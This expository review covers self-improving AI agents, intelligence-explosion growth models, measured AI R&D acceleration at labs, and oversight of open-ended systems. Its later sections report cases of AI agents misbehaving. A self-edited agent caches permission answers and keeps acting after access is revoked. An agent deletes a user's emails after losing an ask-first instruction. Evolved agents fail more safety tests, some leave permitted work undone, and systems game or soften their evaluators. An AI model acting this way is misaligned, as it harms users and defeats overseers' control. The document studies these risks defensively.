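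Starting again from random weights would restore plasticity, but it would also erase everything the model had learned. *FIRE* (2026) reports that, for this reason, fully resetting a language model that had lost plasticity did no better than continuing to train it.

### Edits that are likely to work

Random changes rarely improve a computer program. There are about $6 \times 10^{22}$ ways to replace five characters in a program of 1,000 characters, and most would break it. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that designers of systems that evolve programs usually supply larger building blocks, such as whole if/else statements. This makes each change more likely to work, but the search can only combine the blocks it has.

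A language model trained on code is a more flexible source of changes. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used one that had learned from programmers' edits, so its own edits resembled those a person might try. With MAP-Elites to store the results, it produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots, a kind of program it had not seen in training. The researchers then used these programs to train another model that could design a walker for a particular terrain.

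The training that makes these edits sensible may also make them predictable. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), which studies chains of edits by a language model, raises the concern that the model may steer programs towards standard structures favoured by its training data. This could narrow the search even if nobody had set limits on it. Using several models may help, because their tendencies differ. *DEI* (2026) gives the example that a model trained mainly on Python tutorials will organise code differently from one trained on programming competitions.

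Another option is to combine pieces of different answers. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that this can reach answers the model would almost never write. Let an answer's surprisal be $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model writes it. For long answers, nearly all samples have a surprisal close to the average, $H$, and others are so rare that drawing more samples hardly helps. Now take several samples, cut them at the same $m$ places and join one piece from each. The expected surprisal of the result is at least

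$$H + m\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the minimum amount that each join adds on average. With enough joins, the combined answer has a realistic chance of falling outside the model's usual range.

For example, a model might often write "salt and pepper" and "bread and butter". Combining them gives "salt and butter", which the model would seldom write. Unlikely combinations like this are usually not good, so the method needs a second search to identify the useful ones. Without it, the first search would be little better than random exploration.

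### An agent that edits its own code

An AI agent's abilities depend on its tools and working methods as well as on its language model. These are ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit its own. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, which is impractical for real software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tests replace the proof. The system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

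1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores and few working offspring make an agent more likely to be the parent, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

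The fourth step is a minimal criterion, because an agent that scores lower than its parent can still enter the archive and have offspring. The language models inside the agents never changed, so all the gains came from the surrounding code. For example, the agents learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

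Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests agents on fixing problems in existing software, and Polyglot tests them on programming in several languages. The researchers also ran three reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
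| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the progress, but this version was especially weak because it couldn't undo a change that made the agent worse without breaking it. A version that always built on the best agent avoided that problem and achieved about two-thirds of the full gain on SWE-bench. The rest of the gain is better evidence that keeping weaker agents as stepping stones helps. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

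Self-editing made a similar difference. When the starting agent made all the edits, the gain on SWE-bench tapered off at 63% of the full system's. Only 32.5% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system, which is more direct evidence that the full system became a better source of variation. The comparison would be stronger with more repeats, because Zhang and colleagues give only one score for each reduced version, though they ran the full system three times on Polyglot with consistent results.

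Some of the gains were less general than they appear in the table. The Polyglot scores there come from the 50 tasks that the system used to choose among agents. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller than the one in the table. The code evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5% on that benchmark, but the code evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

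### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at coding. Improving at most other skills doesn't have this effect. An agent that learns to write better poetry, for example, is no better at changing its own code. The system also uses a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test results into instructions for the next edit.

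*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. In their survey, Zong and colleagues place systems that revise their own method of evolving in the last of three stages. In the first stage only the agents adapt, and in the second the environment also adapts.

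The researchers tried hyperagents on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The robot had to walk during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which rewards jumping. Each version had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on new test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

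| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

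The archive and the editable procedure both mattered again, but the zeros in paper review exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, while flipping a coin would score about 0.5. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from learning how to submit an answer. Hyperagents did not significantly outperform a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the tasks, so they seem to have replaced that human work without improving much on it.

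The best evidence that the procedure itself improved comes from applying it to a new task, which was grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze their meta agents and let each produce up to 50 new task agents.

| Parts taken from earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
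| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The earlier runs had added tools for comparing scores across generations and a memory for lessons and plans. One note described a version that judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, and another that was more balanced but less accurate, with a proposal to combine them. Comparing versions and keeping notes in this way is useful for many tasks. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so the gains also include learning to submit an answer in the right format.

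Experience from earlier runs gave hyperagents a better procedure and a head start, but it did not clearly lead to a higher final score. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing during a 200-round search, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.640 and those starting afresh reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Other researchers have started to use the same design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to algorithms that learn to solve optimisation problems, and reports better results than the leading human-designed methods on three classes of problem. These results are further evidence that self-editing agents can find useful variants outside ordinary programming, but each search lasted only 100 steps.

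Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Their experiments kept the language models, tasks and scoring fixed, and the main ones also fixed the rule for choosing parents. Any of these could limit progress even if the agents kept finding better ways to edit themselves. They suggest generating new tasks as the agents improve, which would combine self-editing with the changing environments that helped POET.

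## Research as an open-ended process, from human science to AI that improves AI

The experiments with agents that rewrite their own code ran for at most a couple of hundred rounds, too few to show whether such growth lasts. Human research has gone on for centuries, and economists have records of both its results and the number of people who produced them. This makes it the best-documented case of capability growing over the long run. Economists often describe it with the equation

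$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi},$$

where $A$ is the level of knowledge or technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\theta$ is a constant.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how research output grows with the number of researchers. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 68%, because some of them duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls $\lambda$ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". The other exponent, $\varphi$, measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as microscopes did for biology, and negative if the easy discoveries run out faster than the tools improve.

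### Steady growth needs a growing workforce

Dividing the equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of knowledge, $g = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi - 1}$. For $g$ to stay constant, $L^{\lambda}$ has to rise exactly as fast as $A^{1-\varphi}$. If the number of researchers grows at a rate $n$, this means $\lambda n = (1 - \varphi)g$, so

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1 - \varphi}.$$

If $\lambda = 0.75$, $\varphi = -2$ and the research workforce grows by 4% a year, knowledge grows by 1% a year. The table compares this case with one that has the same starting point but a constant number of researchers.

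| Years | Researchers, growing workforce | Knowledge, growing workforce | Knowledge, fixed workforce | Growth rate, fixed workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 7.4 | 1.65 | 1.36 | 0.40% |
| 100 | 55 | 2.72 | 1.59 | 0.25% |
| 200 | 2,981 | 7.39 | 1.91 | 0.14% |

With a fixed workforce, knowledge follows $(1 + 0.03t)^{1/3}$, which has the same form as the power law for Lenski's bacteria. It never stops rising, but each further gain takes longer. This happens whenever $\varphi$ is below 1, so steady percentage growth lasts only while the number of researchers keeps rising. If $\varphi$ were 1, a fixed workforce could sustain steady percentage growth, and if $\varphi$ were above 1, growth would accelerate.

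### Eighteen times the effort for each doubling

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 35% growth a year. That rate held roughly steady from the early 1970s to 2014, but maintaining it took 18 times as much research effort by the end as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of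 41 since the 1930s.

These figures give a rough value for $\varphi$. If $\lambda$ is 1, research productivity is proportional to $A^{\varphi-1}$. For chips, that productivity fell by 6.8% a year while $A$ rose by 35%, so $1 - \varphi$ is about 0.19 and $\varphi$ is about 0.8. The same calculation for the whole economy gives a $\varphi$ of about −2.

One objection is that the definition understates what researchers achieve. Doubling the transistors on a leading chip meant adding about 2,300 of them in 1971 and more than a billion by the 2010s, so each researcher's output rose enormously when measured in transistors added. The two measures are compatible, because a $\varphi$ of 0.8 means that existing knowledge helped a great deal, but not enough to keep percentage growth steady without more researchers.

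Chip research also produced improvements that a transistor count leaves out, such as lower power use and new types of processor, so the fall in research productivity probably looks steeper than it was. But the true rate of improvement would have had to rise eighteenfold since 1971 to cancel the fall entirely, which is hard to believe. The figure for the whole economy is less reliable, because productivity statistics reflect much besides research and are poor at capturing new products.

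Some of the fall may also come from duplicated work rather than from ideas getting harder to find. With $\lambda = 0.75$, an eighteenfold increase in researchers amounts to only a ninefold increase in effort. Duplication would then explain a factor of two, and harder-to-find ideas would explain the remaining factor of nine.

### When better AI means more researchers

The number of human researchers depends on births, education and hiring, none of which responds quickly to new discoveries. The number of AI researchers depends on how many copies a company can run. In the model that Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, $A$ is the quality of a company's algorithms, and an AI that can fully replace a human researcher takes a certain amount of computing power to run. If better algorithms halve that amount, the same chips can run twice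 as many AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, $L$ is then proportional to $A$, and the research equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda + \varphi}.$$

Growth accelerates if $\lambda + \varphi$ is greater than 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.75 and $\varphi$ is 0.5, and the first doubling of $A$ takes a year. The next takes 0.84 years and the one after that 0.71. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 6.3 years, so it must break down before then. If $\varphi$ is 0 instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. In both cases, feedback drives growth in place of human population growth.

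If discoveries did not get harder, research could accelerate even with logarithmic returns to the number of researchers, similar to the returns to population size in asexual bacteria. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a version in which the growth rate of knowledge $A$ is $\theta \ln L$, where $L$ is the number of researchers. If $L$ is proportional to $A$, the growth rate keeps rising as knowledge accumulates.

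Bloom's figure for the whole economy would not meet the condition, since $0.75 - 2$ is well below 1. But AI research effort can also grow because companies buy more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses what it calls a conservative estimate of that effort's growth and finds that technology could become about 50 times as productive within a decade, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

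For AI algorithms, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent acceleration, but stresses that the data are limited and the models stylised. In September 2026 it judged that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold but were likely approaching it.

### Chips, time and judgement

The condition assumes that researchers are the only input, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

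$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing power})^{0.45}.$$

Measuring research effort with this expression and holding computing power fixed changes the condition for accelerating growth to $0.55\lambda + \varphi > 1$. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\varphi = 0.5$, the left side is 0.91, so growth slows under the same values that previously made it accelerate.

In Greenblatt's formula, extra labour can still make up for scarce computing power, although at a diminishing rate. Whitfill and Wu's model leaves open how far this substitution can go. If labour and computing power replace each other easily, a huge AI workforce can make progress with few experiments. If they don't, a fixed stock of chips caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs.

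Which is closer to the truth depends partly on how large the experiments have to be. If ideas for large models can be tested on small ones, experiments can keep using little compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds it unclear whether tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, it says, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choosing and analysing them. That would help to the extent that researchers now waste experiments, which nobody has measured.

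Time and human judgement can also hold research back. A month-long training run delays an AI researcher as much as a human one. Suppose a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for results or for people to make decisions. Making everything else ten times faster would make the whole project 5.3 times faster, and making everything else instantaneous would make it 10 times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI improvement as both making AI cheaper to run and letting it take over tasks that only people could do before. If AI only became cheaper, the remaining human tasks would limit the speedup, so sustained acceleration requires their share to keep shrinking.

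AI researchers may also have a lower $\lambda$ than human ones, since agents built on one model tend to try the same things.

### What the companies have measured

OpenAI has published the most detail about how much work its agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, total agent time was less than total human working time. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

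*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes agents as producing three days of "research output" for each human day, but this figure measures running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery in the same time. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher, but agents may not be the main cause, since the company notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period.

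The same account suggests which inputs still limit progress. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Computing power also seems scarce. When security restrictions cut the chips assigned to one class of model by 59% in one week in August, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

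In an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu also called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is an insider's judgement and doesn't establish how large the effect is. Even a lab whose models improved only at a steady pace could be getting a lot of help from AI, because when $\varphi$ is below 1, steady progress requires ever more research effort, and AI may be supplying the increase.

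The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

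The estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Its meaning also depends on the index's scale, since a ten-point gain at the top may not represent the same improvement as one at the bottom. Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

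AI's share of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with other causes more important in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that the explanation was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Tadepalli objects that computing power for experiments matters too. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it, and allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The disagreement is partly about how to count the extra chips, since AI may be the reason the company bought them. It matters in practice because, if the chips were essential, limiting them would slow progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*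 proposes publishing how companies divide their computing power, which would help settle the question.

The shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is another possible cause. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023, apparently because of these models. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes about a year of them. They are a better explanation for the earlier change than for the one since October 2025.

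Doubling the pace of progress would take much more than double the research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

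That agreement is weak support. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and framing, and had found in its own research that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

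The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at doubled progress, which lies well inside METR's interval. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August risk report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

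Even if the doubling were certain, it would not show that the condition for acceleration holds. If AI made the research workforce ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would jump, then slow as discoveries got harder. Self-sustaining feedback would keep raising the pace with each generation of models. One year of data is not enough to distinguish these cases. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

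## Oversight when past tests stop being representative

If AI is speeding up AI research, developers' safety tests of earlier systems go out of date sooner. Open-ended systems make this worse because a test samples what a system does today, and these systems keep producing things that today's observer could not have predicted.

Sheth and colleagues express this difficulty as a formula. Let $h(A_u)$ be the harm from the artifact that the system produces at time $u$, and let $M_t$ be what an observer has learned by an earlier time $t$. The estimated risk is the expected harm given that knowledge:

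$$R_t(A_u) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_u) \mid M_t].$$

The observer accepts an artifact if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold, $\varepsilon$. A clearance given at time $t$ fails to carry over if, for some later times $u < v$,

$$R_t(A_u) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_v) > \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a company tolerates an expected loss of up to €1,000 from each version of an agent. It expects next month's version to cause €200 of damage and next year's to cause €5,000. Tests that justify releasing next month's version don't justify releasing next year's.

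Both estimates in the formula use the same knowledge, $M_t$, so the observer already expects the later version to be too risky and can refuse to clear it. The formula leaves out the harder case, where both estimates are below the threshold at time $t$ but the later artifact turns out to be dangerous. Sheth and colleagues do describe this case in words, with the example of a system whose discoveries eventually include a way to make a dangerous biological agent.

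### What novelty implies

Novelty means that an observer's old predictions get worse, which doesn't imply harm. A program that writes ever stranger melodies could be open-ended without hurting anybody. To argue that open-endedness is dangerous, one must also assume that later artifacts can do more harm than the ones people have tested.

Some evidence from AI agents supports this premise. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had evolved through experience with the same agents without that experience, using 3,435 stress-test attempts for each group. The evolved agents had 1,105 safety failures and the unevolved agents had 833. Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unevolved one failed in 242, so evolution removed some failures but added about twice as many. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined gradually as models trained on their own output. *On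 Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless experience.

The definition of open-endedness also doesn't imply that an observer who keeps watching must fall behind. Suppose the random walk's position represents how harmful a system is, and anything above 10 is unsafe. An inspector clears the system at position 0 and leaves. The chance that it is unsafe is about 2% after 25 steps, 14% after 100 and 29% after 400. An inspector who checks after every step can stop the walk as soon as it reaches 11. Novelty makes old clearances unreliable, but whether oversight fails depends on how far the system can move between checks and whether the inspector can recognise harm.

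### An agent that passed every test

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which a clearance expires. An agent at first asks a service for permission before every protected action. A language model then edits the agent's code to make it cheaper to run. The edited agent passes all the tests, but it now stores the service's answer and asks again only when the version number on its access token changes.

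Later, the service introduces delegated permission, so that one user's access can depend on another's. If the second user loses access, the first should lose it too, but the version number on the first user's token stays the same, so the edited agent keeps using its stored answer. The original agent still behaves correctly because it asks every time.

After changes of this kind, 22 of the 24 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited were unsafe. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, and those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by leaving permitted work undone. The edit created a weakness that became dangerous when the agent's surroundings changed, so retesting only when the agent itself changes would have missed the danger.

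### Control against creativity

Concern about controlling open-ended systems predates language-model agents. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) traced it to designers having only indirect influence over such systems. Instead of specifying the result they want, as in ordinary training, designers choose incentives and an environment and hope something useful emerges, much like the regulators of an economy. What emerges can act against those incentives, as when biological evolution, which rewarded only survival and reproduction, produced people who use birth control.

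Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that would help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share. These restrictions would probably slow progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

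The cited historical evidence is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without controlling the pests they were meant to eat. One likely reason is that the breeders could inspect each generation before choosing the next, while nobody could remove the toads once they had spread.

Hughes and colleagues add that people can't guide a system if they don't understand what it produces. They say such a system would also stop being open-ended for its human observers, because they could no longer learn from it. On this view, keeping the system understandable makes it both safer and more useful. But the system could keep running after people stopped understanding it, and it might still be open-ended for another AI. Learning to predict a system's output is also different from learning to judge whether that output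 is harmful.

Because some failures will be impossible to foresee, Hughes and colleagues want safety measures that grow stronger with each failure. That only works if the failures are small enough to recover from.

### Testing again after every change

The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests whenever the agent or its surroundings change. In *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), the evidence behind a safety decision decays at a different rate for each system, and a new certification is due once that evidence falls below a set level.

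Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy in 48 further runs, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system to store and select agents. When the system kept ranking agents by their old scores, it was still selecting an unsafe one in 22 runs, although the archive contained a correct alternative each time. Retesting the stored agents fixed all 22 on the updated tests, but 3 of the 48 selected agents were still unsafe on combinations of events that those tests didn't cover.

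Detecting a failure does not by itself make a system safe. In 14 cases, the current agent and both proposed replacements all failed. In all 14, a rule that kept the current agent running left the system unsafe, while a rule that restored the original agent made it safe.

Testing each change separately can miss dangers that arise only when changes combine. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem as unsolved. Suppose one update lets an agent read customer records and another lets it send emails. Either might be harmless alone, but together they allow the agent to leak the records.

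Errors also add up over a long run. If a test wrongly passes 1% of unsafe changes, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 unsafe proposals. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) deals with a similar problem by limiting the chance, over a whole run, of accepting any change that isn't an improvement. Later changes then have to share what remains of the error allowance.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how costly such a limit can be when the test is for safety. Suppose a test gives every proposed change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the test may wrongly accept a share $\delta$ of unsafe changes, the largest share of safe changes it can accept is

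$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + 1\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Now let the values of $\delta$ add up to no more than 1 over the whole run. With a million proposals, $\delta$ can average only one in a million. A change then has to score 4.75 standard deviations above the typical unsafe change, and only 87 in a million safe ones do. The table also shows what happens with a better test, one that separates the two curves by three standard deviations.

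| Proposed changes | Most safe changes accepted, weaker test | Most safe changes accepted, better test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 464 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | about 39,800 |

With the weaker test, a thousand times as many proposals yield less than five times as many accepted improvements, which is a serious obstacle to unlimited growth under a fixed test. But the better test accepts over 450 times as many changes from the same million proposals, so the limit depends heavily on test quality, which developers can improve.

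### Monitors and overseers that learn

People can't run full tests on everything a busy system produces. Sheth and colleagues suggest layers of monitoring, in which monitors that use little compute screen every output and pass suspicious ones to more capable reviewers. The first layer is the weak point. If its monitors flag 90% of familiar dangers but only 20% of a new kind, even perfect reviewers will catch only 20% of the new kind, because they never see the rest.

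*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents that produce actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Adding AI reviewers would increase review capacity, but Gong and colleagues warn that reviewers trained on shared data may miss the same problems.

Another proposal is to let the overseer adapt alongside the system. This could help the overseer recognise new dangers, but an attacker and a defender that coevolve can specialise against each other and leave other weaknesses untested. An overseer that learns from the system's output may also become more lenient, particularly if selection favours agents that merely look safe. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) warns that a system able to revise its own evaluators may drift from its original goals or learn to game its scores.

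Suppose last year's overseer judged 10% of an agent's actions harmful, and this year's overseer judges 6% of the new agent's actions harmful but only 4% of the old agent's. The new agent is worse by this year's standard, and its rate is below 10% only because the overseer has become more lenient. Gong and colleagues recommend cross-checking agents and overseers in this way, which requires developers to keep old versions of both. The check can detect drift in the overseer's standard, but not a danger that both overseers miss.

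The procedure that approves changes may itself change, as in hyperagents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a revised procedure might relax its own standards, so developers have to recheck earlier guarantees. Gong and colleagues would leave approval of such revisions to an authority that the system cannot alter or replace.

### Limits on each step, and fixed rules

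If tests are reliable only for behaviour close to what people have already examined, developers can limit how far each version departs from the last. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a set distance of known safe behaviour, or limiting how much more complex each artifact may be. *SAHOO* (2026) similarly limits self-improving models by requiring an index of goal drift to stay below a threshold.

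Small steps can still add up. If each version may differ from the last by 1%, a quantity can grow to 2.7 times its original size in 100 versions without breaking the limit. Limiting the distance from the original version instead would prevent this, but it would also end open-ended growth. The size of a change also may not match how dangerous it is. Storing a permission check was a small edit that changed nothing the tests could detect.

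Scrivens proposes a stricter limit that keeps errors from accumulating. The gate accepts only changes that stay within a proven safe distance of known safe settings, so it never accepts an unsafe one. In a trial on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gate accepted 35% of safe changes, although the guarantee relied partly on estimated constants. The method requires a precise definition of "unsafe", which is available for a robot that must not hit a wall but not for an agent that does research. A system could also make endless changes within the safe distance without ever doing anything very new, and it would need a new proof to go further.

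Fixed rules avoid the problem of measuring distance, because some actions can stay forbidden however much the system changes. But they are hard to apply. After the service introduced delegation, the rule that an agent must have permission was still right, but the agent's way of checking for permission no longer worked. Narrow rules, such as lists of forbidden words, are easier to check but miss anything their authors didn't think of.

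A rule given to an agent also stops working if the agent loses it. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software discarded an instruction to ask before acting, and the agent started deleting the user's emails. Software outside the agent can enforce a rule more reliably. In Zhang's experiments, such software blocked unauthorised actions, though some of the evolved agents still failed to complete permitted work.

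### Must speed, novelty and safety conflict?

Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two must make the third worse. They attribute this conflict to the core properties of open-ended search, but don't explain how it arises. One plausible reason is that faster production leaves less time for checking, while greater novelty makes each check harder. For example, suppose reviewers have a fixed 100 hours a day, and need one hour to check a familiar artifact and five to check a very new one. They can review 100 familiar artifacts or 20 very new ones a day. If a system releases 100 very new ones a day, 80 will go unreviewed.

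That argument seems right but incomplete, because better tools for reviewers could raise all three limits at once. Many systems are also run so carelessly that they could be made safer with little sacrifice. In Zhang's main study, agents that had to pass full tests still cost over 43% less to run than the original, excluding the cost of the tests. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared rules for accepting updates to an agent. Under a rule that accepted every update with a higher score on a validation set, an average of 46% of accepted updates were actually worse. A stricter statistical rule cut this to 3% and gave the largest final gain in performance. "Worse" here meant less capable rather than more harmful, but the result shows that a stricter rule can speed up progress by preventing setbacks.

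Sheth and colleagues illustrate the conflict with one example, OpenClaw, but do not measure it. OpenClaw gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its registry grew to over 5,400 add-on skills, in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Without a comparable registry that grew more slowly, nobody can tell how many of the vulnerabilities were due to rapid growth.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different trilemma, that a society of AI agents cannot simultaneously keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it began. The proof uses the inequality that limits what self-play can learn about the outside world to show that, without outside correction, the agents' information about human safety standards cannot increase. But the inequality allows that information to stay constant, so it doesn't show that safety must decline. The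 argument for decline depends on extra assumptions, mainly that agents gradually lose safe behaviour that is missing from their training samples.

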